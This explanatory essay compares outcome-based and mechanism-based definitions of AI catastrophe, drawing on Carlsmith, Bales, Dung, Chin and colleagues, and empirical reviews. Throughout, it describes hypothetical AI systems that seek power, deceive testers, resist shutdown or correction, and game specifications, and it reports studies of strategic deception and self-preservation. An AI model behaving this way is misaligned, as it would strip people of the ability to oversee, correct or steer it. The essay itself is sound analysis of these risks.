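# Defining AI catastrophe by the loss of human power rather than by its cause

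## Two ways to define an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is a possible event in which artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a whole civilization, up to human extinction. No such event has happened yet, so the term gets its meaning from definitions, which come in two kinds. An outcome-based definition identifies the catastrophe by the state people end up in, whatever the cause. The outcome considered here is human disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's power to shape its own future. A mechanism-based definition identifies the catastrophe by the process that produces it. The process usually named is AI systems gaining power against the wishes of the people who built them.

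Death and poisoning differ in the same way. Death is an outcome, which a doctor can establish without knowing whether the cause was a stroke, a fall or a dose of arsenic. Poisoning is a process, which a toxicologist establishes by tracing a substance into the body, even if the patient recovers. A hospital counts deaths to find out how many patients it lost, while a pesticide regulator counts poisonings, including mild ones, because they provide information about the substance. A third sort of term, "fatal poisoning", requires both the process and the outcome, so it excludes deaths from other causes and poisonings that people survive. Writers on AI risk use terms of all three sorts, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

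### Existential catastrophe

The broadest outcome-based term in the field is "existential catastrophe". In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) slightly reworded the threat as the "premature" extinction of that life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. The word "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

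In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives a shorter definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and defines an existential risk as a risk of that destruction. Besides extinction, the obvious case, Ord includes a collapse of civilization from which there is no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. He later sorts these cases by the kind of future that gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world where civilization survives in a terrible form.

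Neither author includes a cause in the definition, so very different causes can qualify. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity could suddenly go extinct includes nuclear war, an engineered virus, an asteroid, and self-replicating nanomachines released on purpose or by accident. Its one entry for artificial intelligence is a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. In his example, its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. Bostrom also includes an entry for "something unforeseen", which makes sense only if the outcome defines the category, because no one can specify an unforeseen cause in advance.

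The same paper mentions a cause in only one of its four classes, the sudden extinctions Bostrom calls "bangs", which result from an accident or a deliberate act. Another class, the "whimper", is a slow catastrophe in which a civilization develops in a direction that gradually and irrevocably leads to the loss of nearly everything people value. In the 2013 paper Bostrom replaced these with four classes based on how far humanity gets. Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity (roughly, the most control over nature that is feasible), survives without reaching it, reaches it in an irremediably flawed way, or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them. An existential catastrophe in this sense might not look like a disaster to anyone living through it.

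Human disempowerment is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, and a somewhat different type of outcome. Applying Ord's "potential" or Bostrom's "desirable" requires some view of what would make a future good. Whether people still steer their civilization is closer to a question of fact, though some cases are hard to decide. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent human disempowerment as one of three endpoints, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. They define it as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and of any realistic means of restoring that influence, and they allow that people might remain alive and materially prosperous throughout. They add that calling this state existential requires a further judgment about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

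### The vocabulary of mechanisms

The terms for causes come mostly from a debate about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls a system's behaviour misaligned when its designers did not intend it and it arises from problems with the system's objectives. The second condition excludes plain incompetence. If a share-trading system loses money because it misjudged a price, its designers did not intend the loss, but the system was still pursuing the goal they gave it. Carlsmith compares misalignment to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target, or to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

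Most misaligned behaviour does not threaten anyone's future. In Carlsmith's example, a system runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system does not try to extend its control over the grid or stop engineers from correcting it. In misaligned power-seeking, which is more dangerous, an AI system actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. "Power" here means whatever helps many different agents reach many different goals, such as money, computing resources or useful technology. Carlsmith's six-premise argument for existential catastrophe centres on this mechanism. A system can seek power in this sense without having feelings, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that it can be dangerous without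 being conscious or hostile.

The term "AI takeover" is defined by both a cause and an outcome. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses it for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. He mentions two routes to disempowerment that are not takeovers. A group of people might use AI to seize power over everybody else, or AI might spread into so many parts of life that the world becomes too complex for people to understand and steer.

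Humans would not necessarily lose power if an AI system gained it, although the word "takeover" presupposes that they would. Bales observes that one party can gain the capacity to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, for example, while the patients gain capacities too. An AI system might acquire the kinds of power that do reduce other people's power, but that requires a separate argument. Bales thinks much of the writing on takeover has concentrated on whether AI systems could acquire vast power and has neglected whether humans would lose power as a result.

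### Four cases

If the mechanism is misaligned power-seeking and the outcome is permanent human disempowerment, there are four combinations.

| | Humanity permanently loses its power over the future | Humanity keeps that power, or wins it back |
|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned power-seeking** | A successful takeover: AI systems seize money, weapons and infrastructure, and nobody can dislodge them | Contained power-seeking: a system takes control of part of a network, and its operators shut it down |
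| **No misaligned power-seeking** | Gradual displacement: people delegate one decision after another until they can no longer take any of them back | An ordinary malfunction: a trading system misjudges a share price and loses money |

Both kinds of definition give the same verdict on the takeover and on the malfunction. The dispute is about the other two cells.

An AI system might seek power but be contained before humans lose theirs. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that such failures will grow more severe, with deployed systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale, and that people will still contain and correct at least some of them. Recalls, new laws and international agreements might follow. The damage could still be enormous. In Carlsmith's argument, one premise is that power-seeking does more than a trillion dollars' worth of harm, and the next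 is that it permanently disempowers nearly everyone. Under a definition based on mechanism, a contained incident and a takeover belong to the same category. Under one based on outcome, only the takeover is a catastrophe, though the contained incident may be a terrible accident and a warning.

Through gradual displacement, people could lose power even if no AI system pursued a goal its designers did not intend. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one way this could happen, in which people and institutions hand consequential decisions to automated systems because the systems are more capable, cheaper or more reliable. Each handover may be reasonable at the time, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could challenge a decision, change an objective or withdraw a system, until people have little effective influence despite their formal authority. Sienicki and Sienicki caution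 that delegation by itself is common and usually reversible, so a claim of permanent disempowerment must also explain why people could not reverse it.

They also make the point in the notation of probability. Let E be any of their three existential endpoints and C an AI-related disaster on the scale of civilization. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The second term covers gradual disempowerment without a disaster, and an analyst may drop it only by assuming outright that it is zero. C stands for a disaster in this formula, but the same arithmetic holds if D stands for permanent disempowerment and M for misaligned power-seeking:

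P(D) = P(D and M) + P(D and not M).

The two terms on the right correspond to the two cells in the left-hand column of the table. Even a good argument about rogue AI systems is directly relevant only to the first term.

Power-seeking is a property of particular systems that engineers can look for, provoke in tests and try to remove, whereas nobody has ever observed permanent disempowerment. But a person who wants humans to keep their influence over the future has no evident reason to care less about losing it gradually than about having it taken by force. A definition based on mechanisms also leaves out any catastrophe whose mechanism is not on its list.

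Some cases fit the table awkwardly. Carlsmith's electrical grid belongs with the malfunctions as long as the mechanism is power-seeking. If the mechanism were any misalignment, the grid would move up a row, so a mechanism-based definition also depends on how broadly its author defines the mechanism. Bales's case, in which a group of people uses AI to seize power, belongs in the lower row because the AI does what its users want. Its column depends on whether humanity counts as having lost power when a few people hold all of it.

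### What counts, what causes it, how bad it is

Arguments about AI catastrophe often run three questions together: what state of affairs would count as the catastrophe, what would cause it, and how bad it would be. Answering one leaves the others largely open, and some familiar disagreements are between people who are answering different questions. For example, when someone worries about gradual displacement, one common
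 reply is that AI systems have no desire for power, which addresses the cause, and another is that everybody would be rich, which addresses part of how bad the outcome would be. Neither reply settles whether people would still have a say in their own future.

It can be hard to separate a catastrophe from its causes. Greaves imagines a person who helps somebody across the road and unforeseeably causes a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. If an existential catastrophe is any event that brings about the loss of most of the future's value, then helping that pedestrian was one. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange, though not clearly wrong, and considers whether to say that a harmless act caused a catastrophe without being one. The usual reason for saying so is that a catastrophe's harm must lie within the event itself. That rule works reasonably well for a tsunami, where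 the deaths are part of what people mean by the event. It fails for existential catastrophes, because most of what makes them terrible lies in the long future that follows. Similarly, a careless AI deployment that leads to disempowerment decades later is a cause of the catastrophe, and whether to call it part of the catastrophe too is a choice of wording.

Badness is harder to separate from existential catastrophe, because the definition includes an evaluation. Even so, Bostrom counts every premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life as an existential catastrophe, while granting that some theories of value would judge some of these extinctions relatively benign. His definition doesn't require the event to be bad all things considered. Disempowerment is easier to separate from badness. Bales asks whether AI systems would disempower people and mostly sets aside how undesirable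 that would be, noting that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control. Carlsmith's argument also has separate premises for the claim that AI systems permanently disempower humanity and the claim that this is an existential catastrophe. A reader could accept the first and reject the second, for instance by expecting the systems to create a good future of their own accord, though Carlsmith doubts that this optimism is safe.

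The cause of the loss may still affect how bad it is. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who did not choose it. He allows that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be the right path, provided people choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing. A handover, in which people who could have refused deliberately transfer authority to AI systems, might therefore leave humanity with as little power as a takeover would but deserve a different moral judgment. Someone can hold that view and still define the loss by its outcome, because they can use the outcome to decide whether the loss has occurred and then consider the cause when judging how bad it is.

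## Power-seeking as the defining mechanism

Carlsmith's argument, made public in 2021, uses six premises to get from power-seeking by AI to an existential catastrophe by 2070. It concerns systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. A system has advanced capability if it beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough for it to work out the effects of gaining or keeping power over people, such as what it could do with more computing power or what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as a planner but has no strategic awareness,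 because its model of the world covers only the board.

Power in Carlsmith's broad sense gives an agent more options, so an agent with almost any objective has some reason to want more of it. He suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name. His hypothesis, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that if a strategically aware planner pursues faulty objectives, some of its misbehaviour will by default be power-seeking. Following Bostrom, he lists what the system might try to secure, including its own survival, protection of its objectives from change, greater cognitive ability, better technology and more resources. In a harmless example, the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but the agents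 learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because these made a large difference to who won.

### The six premises

Carlsmith states each premise, and assigns it a credence, or subjective probability, on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. The last column shows the running product of these credences.

| Premise (by 2070) | Kind of claim | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
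| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | Background: capability | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Background: incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | Mechanism | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | Mechanism | 65% | 13.5% |
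| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | Outcome | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Value judgment | 95% | 5.1% |

The first two premises don't cover what the systems would do. People can have an incentive to build APS systems without wanting a dangerous one. In Carlsmith's example, if people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though their customers would prefer fire-resistant ones. His main reason for doubt about the second premise is that specialized systems might do the valuable work together without their combination amounting to a strategic planner.

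The third premise introduces power-seeking as the mechanism. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways in any physically possible circumstances. The premise concerns the easier task of building one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet. People can influence those circumstances by monitoring the system, and can also limit its capabilities. He is therefore unsure how hard this task will be, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the system deceives its testers. A system that would misbehave might still look attractive because of such deception, or because it is so profitable that its owners overestimate their control.

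The fourth premise moves from what people build to what the systems do after deployment. It also specifies an amount of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so it isn't purely a claim about mechanism. Carlsmith thinks the least responsible developers would be the first to use risky systems and that others would feel pressure to follow. He weighs this against the strong incentives to avoid mistakes on such a scale and the chance that earlier, smaller failures would have alerted people.

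Only the fifth premise states that humans lose power, and it requires the loss to result from the power-seeking described in the fourth. Carlsmith sees a very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of everyone, though he thinks a world that had suffered that much damage would be in serious trouble. The sixth premise is an evaluation, and he gives it a 95% probability while admitting that he has not thought about it much.

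On these numbers, the probability of catastrophe depends on which premise defines it. The probability is 13.5% that misaligned power-seeking does a trillion dollars of damage and 5.4% that it permanently disempowers humanity. The difference, about 8 percentage points, is the probability that AI systems do this damage but people keep their power over the future or win it back.

Carlsmith doesn't claim much precision for his figure of roughly 5%. His central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he has in mind. Using low and high values for the premises gives results from about 1% to about 40%. The number of premises could also bias the answer. If people hesitate to assign very high probabilities, every extra premise lowers the product. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reached about 5%. He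 concedes that this is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from 5% to more than 10%, but he didn't give new credences for the premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post from late 2025, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That figure has no end date and covers catastrophes other than misaligned power-seeking, so it can't be read as a further update of the earlier estimate.

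### One route to disempowerment

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises underestimates even the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. A commenter on his forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, noticed that he treated the two figures as roughly equivalent, but the report calls the product a lower bound. The product leaves out cases where developers build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, where someone deploys a dangerous system by accident, or where a system too simple to qualify as APS seeks power. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases.

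The probability of permanent disempowerment from any AI-related cause, P(D), is a different quantity. The earlier formula split it into two terms, one for disempowerment with misaligned power-seeking and one for disempowerment without it. The first five premises concern only the first term, which on Carlsmith's numbers is at least 5.4% by 2070. He explicitly leaves out scenarios that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, so he gives no number for the second term. A reader who accepts all his credences and also sees a 10% chance that people permanently lose power over the same period without any misaligned power-seeking should put P(D) at no less than 15.4%. A reader who is certain that the third premise is false, which reduces the six-premise product to zero, would still need a separate estimate for the second term.

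The philosopher Leonard Dung published a related argument in 2024, with disempowerment itself as the conclusion. He defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future, and he counts extinction as an instance. His five premises all concern the period up to 2100:

1. Humanity becomes capable of building AI that could permanently disempower it.
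2. If so, somebody builds such AI.
3. If so, somebody builds a misaligned version.
4. If so, some misaligned version tries to disempower humanity.
5. If so, it succeeds.

The last step is nearly true by definition, because Dung calls an AI system capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. He notes that the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises all being true. None of the premises is about value, so a reader can accept the argument without deciding how bad disempowerment would be.

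Dung's argument, like Carlsmith's, combines the two kinds of definition because it names an outcome and reaches it through misaligned AI. His general definition of the outcome would also cover gradual displacement by well-behaved systems, though none of his premises leads there. When he describes disempowerment short of extinction, he narrows the outcome by including part of the mechanism. In those cases, AI systems form goals independently of human wishes and decide how people live, much as humans now decide how chimpanzees live. Dung's fourth premise is also stricter than Carlsmith's version because it requires AI that tries to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's systems need only seek power for some other purpose, and people could lose theirs as a side effect.

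### How wide the category is

Carlsmith's account of this risk does not assume any dramatic leap in AI capabilities, though he reports that some people think the risk depends on one. He distinguishes five things they may have in mind: very rapid progress, a break from past trends, one actor pulling far ahead of the rest, an explosion of AI-driven AI research, and a single system that keeps improving itself. Gradual progress would give people more time to notice and correct failures, but they might find no lasting solution, and careless developers might continue regardless.

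The argument also covers cases where no single AI system dominates the world. Many misaligned systems of similar ability could compete and bargain with one another while people lost influence over all of them. Carlsmith compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who have no power over humans even though no single human or institution rules the world. The systems don't have to surpass humans at everything, and an APS system can consist of many smaller systems working together.

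Power-seeking doesn't have to be violent either. Carlsmith lists weapons and sabotage among the possible means, but also investing, selling products, hiring people and persuading them. He says an AI system's main path to power could rely heavily on peaceful methods such as providing valuable goods and services. Developers might even remove a system's tendency to harm people directly but leave its other ways of seeking power intact.

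A category this wide comes close to gradual displacement. Suppose that firms give AI systems increasing authority over purchasing, hiring and lending because the systems do the work well. This is misaligned power-seeking if the systems have faulty objectives and do good work partly to gain more authority, but not if they are only doing the work. An observer might be unable to tell the two cases apart for years, because a misaligned system with long-term goals could, in Carlsmith's view, have good strategic reasons to behave well long after deployment. Classifying the case by mechanism therefore requires knowing the systems' objectives, while classifying it by outcome requires knowing whether the firms, and the people who depend on them, could still take the authority back.

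### What the category leaves out

The definition requires that some AI system seek power, however peaceful and slow the process. This excludes losses that result from delegation to systems with no tendency to seek it, as well as catastrophes in which a system has faulty objectives but never tries to gain or keep power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) describes misaligned power-seeking as one class of risk within "loss of control", one of two pathways that the British government's AI Safety Summit considered in 2023. The other was misuse, and Hadshar notes that some scholars had proposed a third, through the interactions of many agents.

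The category also excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power and the AI systems do what their designers intend. For Carlsmith, getting AI systems to behave as intended is only part of making AI go well, partly because the designers' intentions may be bad. Better alignment wouldn't prevent this kind of seizure. A would-be dictator has reason to want obedient AI systems, so a technique that prevents misaligned power-seeking could make those systems more useful to him.

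The last case excluded is willing handover, because Carlsmith's argument concerns disempowerment that people did not intend. The boundary is unclear when people foresee power-seeking but don't want it. Suppose a company believes that its new system will probably seek power, doesn't want it to, and deploys it anyway to beat a competitor. Carlsmith counts the system's behaviour as unintended, though he admits that this way of drawing the line isn't particularly principled. The more confident the company is that the system will take power and keep it, the more the deployment resembles a handover, though it would still be imposed on everyone outside the company.

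### Why classify by mechanism

The main reason to keep power-seeking as a separate category is that a system that seeks power will resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it. A capable power-seeking system would work against the people trying to correct it, possibly with more skill than they have. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for studying this form of loss of control, which is that recovery from a system that actively resists correction is harder than recovery from one that is merely unpredictable. Carlsmith argues that the harm from a system that doesn't seek power is easier to contain, because the system has only the power people already gave it and won't fight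 to keep it.

The category also supports predictions. If instrumental convergence is correct, systems with very different objectives should show some of the same tendencies, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. Researchers can test for these tendencies without first knowing a system's ultimate goal.

Knowing the mechanism also points to particular remedies. Whether a system seeks power in practice depends on its objectives, capabilities and circumstances, so developers can try to change any of the three. Knowing that the fault lies in the objectives can also keep developers from settling for a fix that only hides it. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that is penalized for lying during training and may learn to tell only the lies that nobody will detect. Its observed behaviour improves, but the underlying problem remains. These remedies would do little against a dictator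 with obedient AI, who would have to be checked by courts, rivals or voters.

But people may still fail to correct a system that doesn't resist them, as Carlsmith's own comparison with climate change suggests. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at high levels by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem continued to grow. He uses this history to show that warnings may not be enough. It also shows that a harmful process can continue without being an adversary, because people who benefit from its causes may oppose fixing it. Firms and governments that depend on AI systems could likewise protect those systems from correction even if the systems don't seek power. The difference between an adversary and passive damage is a good reason to study power-seeking separately, but a much weaker reason to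 treat it as the only serious route to disempowerment.

In 2023 the case for expecting power-seeking rested mostly on theory. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game was rewarded for hitting targets, so it drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. But she judged the evidence for existential risk from misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive", and found no public example of an AI system seeking power in this way.

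By 2026 there were more experiments to assess, and Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could enable power-seeking, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They checked whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole of it, and was likely to hold outside the experiment. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the direction and quality of the evidence rather than a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, though it remains unclear whether the systems were deceiving people in pursuit of a goal or following patterns suggested by artificial prompts. The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and the two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. No study did well on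 whether its results would carry over to real use. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Better evidence may also be hard to obtain, because realistic tests of the most dangerous properties could be too dangerous to run responsibly.

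## What humanity would lose

Defining a catastrophe by its outcome requires saying what people would lose. "Power" alone is too vague. Carlsmith's broad sense of the word suits a study of what AI systems might seek, but people could lack power in several quite different ways. They might be taking orders from a machine, unable to feed themselves, or living comfortably in a world whose direction they no longer influence.

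### Power over people and power to act

Philosophers distinguish power-over from power-to. Bales takes a rough definition of power-over from the political scientist Robert Dahl: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do things B would not otherwise do. A prison guard has this kind of power over inmates. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, whether or not anyone else is involved. Someone who learns to drive, for example, gains power-to.

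Having power over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach does it for the sake of their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales therefore reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over people. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it to ignore or act against people's interests.

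His other two forms of disempowerment are incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Incapacitation is a loss of power-to, specifically the capacity to build a flourishing life by finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that seem worthwhile. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss, as a species, of the influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilization. If a single human dictator ran the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, although nearly everyone would be dominated.

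Each form could occur without the other two. An AI system with a modest goal might control a town's water supply and threaten to cut it off unless the residents maintain its equipment every Saturday. It would dominate them, but they could still lead decent lives, and human governments would still decide where the world is heading. Incapacitation would occur alone if AI systems used up the water and fertile land of one region. The people there could no longer support themselves, but nobody would give them orders, and humans elsewhere would still run civilization. Bales describes a case of disenfranchisement alone, in which people live freely on Earth, keep most of its resources and govern themselves well, but AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization across it, leaving humans with no say in nearly all of what happens.

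Bales isn't sure that the galactic case counts as "disempowerment". He thinks that depends partly on how bad the arrangement is, including whether the AI systems build something morally desirable with their share. So although disempowerment is easier to separate from badness than existential catastrophe is, it isn't completely separate.

### Why AI could gain power without people losing it

A simple argument runs from AI gaining power to humans losing it:

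1. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses power.
2. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
3. Therefore, other parties, plausibly including humans, will lose power.

Bales finds that this argument equivocates on "power". The first premise is true of power over others, at least when that power is illegitimate, because nobody can dominate without somebody else being dominated. It is false of power-to, the means of getting things done, as his example of the cancer cure shows. But instrumental convergence, the usual reason for believing the second premise, concerns power-to. So no single sense of "power" both makes the first premise true and lets instrumental convergence directly support the second.

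The conclusion could still be true, but it needs a longer argument. For the sake of discussion, Bales assumes that AI systems seek and acquire substantial power-to and that their goals include no concern for human flourishing. Such systems could want power over people because human labour might help them reach their goals, and because people left to themselves might switch them off or build rivals.

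Whether this would be domination depends on what makes power illegitimate. If power is legitimate only when its holder aims to benefit the people under it, then a system that pursues only its own ends dominates people however well it treats them. If people only have to benefit in practice, whatever the holder's aims, then a system that pays good wages for human work may not dominate anyone.

Domination need not involve incapacitation or disenfranchisement. An AI system could direct people's work by employing them, and could protect itself by denying them a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Bales thinks these further losses become more plausible if some systems have broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. For a share-trading system, a broad goal would be to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. A narrow goal would be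 to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. A system that pursued the broad goal as far as possible would always have more to gain, so it might extract as much work from people as it could and treat even minor interference as a threat. It would also have a reason to direct civilization's resources towards its goal, whereas a system with a one-minute task would have little use for them. Many systems with narrow goals might together produce the same effects, but Bales leaves the details for separate work.

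The argument also requires AI capabilities to be neither too weak nor too strong. Weak systems couldn't gain power over humanity, and very strong ones might have no reason to, because they could do people's work better themselves and people would pose little threat to them. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone. The zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to need human labour or be threatened by human resistance. If it does exist and AI improves fairly continuously, some systems should pass through it. A system that later left the zone might leave people alone, in which case their disempowerment would be temporary.

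Even within the zone, the case is most straightforward if force works better than trade. Countries sometimes go to war for what other people produce, but often they buy it, because war is expensive and the attacker may lose. An AI system that used force would risk retaliation by people with AI systems of their own. If several powerful systems existed, people might also ally with some of them against others. Trade could therefore be the safer way for a system to obtain labour and avoid attack. Bales doesn't regard trade as harmless, and mentions critics who see China's Belt and Road investments as a way to gain power over other countries. But anyone who expects trade with AI systems to disempower people has to explain how it would do so.

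People could also lose power without any AI system trying to control them. Land and minerals are limited, so a system that acquires them may leave less for everyone else. Using power can also disempower people, because it changes the world they have to live in. Bales cites the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that a person who plants trees or poisons a forest decides what later generations will be able to do. This route to disempowerment doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, since a system might take what people need even if those people were neither useful nor dangerous to it. It still depends heavily on systems having broad goals, because a few systems with modest goals would need only modest resources.

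Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether a takeover would radically disempower people. Besides the conditions already described, they include that AI systems will outnumber humans and that people will voluntarily give these systems substantial power. Radical disempowerment could occur without all ten claims being true, and it wouldn't be certain even if they were. Bales considers the case relatively strong if the most demanding assumptions hold, but finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

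That conclusion is about takeover. Someone who rejects most of the ten claims can still use the three forms of disempowerment to describe what people would lose through other causes, such as delegating too much to AI.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

People could also lose power without AI systems gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that somebody wants. Most official texts use "loss of control" to mean that people can't direct or stop AI systems, but Chin and colleagues are concerned with whether people can still do what matters to them. They give the example of a farmer who can't cook and goes hungry despite a great harvest.

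The definition excludes goals that nobody can plausibly attain, such as travelling faster than light or reliably winning a fair lottery. It also excludes anything that will happen whatever anyone does, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise. The "entity" is whoever sets the goal, which may be a person, a company or a whole country, and the "system" is the means of achieving it. The two can overlap. In the Apollo programme, the United States set the goal of putting a man on the Moon, and much of the country, including up to 400,000 workers, became part of the system for achieving it.

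Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. An entity in control must be able to set goals and change them. Goals form a hierarchy, and people revise lower ones to protect higher ones. For example, a traveller stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by booking a later flight, but may lose it by refusing to change plans.

A working control loop is also necessary. The system has to sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense the effect. A thermostat that keeps an office within two degrees of 20°C does all of this. The loop can fail at any stage. Sensing fails, for example, when a bus company plans its routes from app data that leaves out elderly passengers, and the company may then cut services they need.

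Control requires what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called "requisite variety", which means enough capacity to deal with whatever the environment produces. An office heater may work well all winter and then fail in a blizzard because it can't produce enough heat, or because somebody has set it never to run at full power, to save fuel. Chin and colleagues call what a system can do its intrinsic variety and what it will actually do its effective variety, and control depends on effective variety.

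Finally, the goals of a system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. If a delivery driver steals the parcels, the company has lost control of its deliveries, even though the driver remains in control of his own goals.

On this account, an entity is in control of a plausible goal if it has a system available that can reliably achieve that goal. An entity can therefore be in control of one goal but not another, so the question of whether people are in control is incomplete until someone specifies which people and which goals.

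Chin and colleagues also speak of being in control generally, which means setting only plausible goals and using systems that can reliably achieve them. Taken literally, this means people could regain control by giving up every ambition they could no longer fulfil. The added requirement that they set their goals freely helps, but it may be hard to tell resignation from a free change of mind. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring a person's power as the range of possible goals they could attain, whatever they want, so people gain no power by giving up goals they can't attain. The measure draws on the economist Amartya Sen's work on capabilities and is a formal relative of power-to.

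AI can disrupt human control without gaining control itself. In one of Chin and colleagues' examples, AI makes evidence cheap to fabricate, but checking it remains expensive for courts. Enough fabricated evidence could leave a court unable to reach reliable verdicts, even though no AI system would be deciding cases in its place. Several entities can also lose control at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces in 2025. A failure at one of these companies could therefore disable many firms together without any rival gaining from it.

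Bales describes disenfranchisement partly as a state in which AI systems, rather than humans, play the key role in shaping society. He also says that humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over civilization's shape. The second wording is better for defining a catastrophe by its outcome, because it includes a world whose direction neither humans nor AI systems control.

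### Elections that change nothing

An invented case can help compare the two accounts. In a rich country, parties compete freely, officials count the votes honestly and voters replace governments. But AI systems draft the budget, set electricity prices and run the ports, and their plans depend on each other so closely that a minister who changed one part would risk shortages within weeks. Every new government therefore keeps the plans it inherits. The systems work as their designers intended, and incomes keep rising, so any disempowerment is relative (a loss of influence) rather than absolute (a loss of the means to live).

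On Bales's account, the voters are not obviously incapacitated. They have homes, friends and leisure, though someone who thinks a flourishing life includes taking part in public decisions might still call them incapacitated. Whether they are dominated is harder to judge. The systems give nobody orders, so they aren't actively dominating anyone. But on a view Bales attributes to the philosopher Philip Pettit, the ability to control people is enough. On that view, if the systems could coerce the voters and had no need to heed their interests, the voters would be dominated even if the systems never coerced them.

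Disenfranchisement is the closest description of what the voters have lost, but Bales applies that term to the whole species. Some humans still shape civilization if other countries govern themselves, or if the company that maintains the systems secretly chooses the plans. The case fully counts as disenfranchisement only if the same thing has happened everywhere and no group of people is in control.

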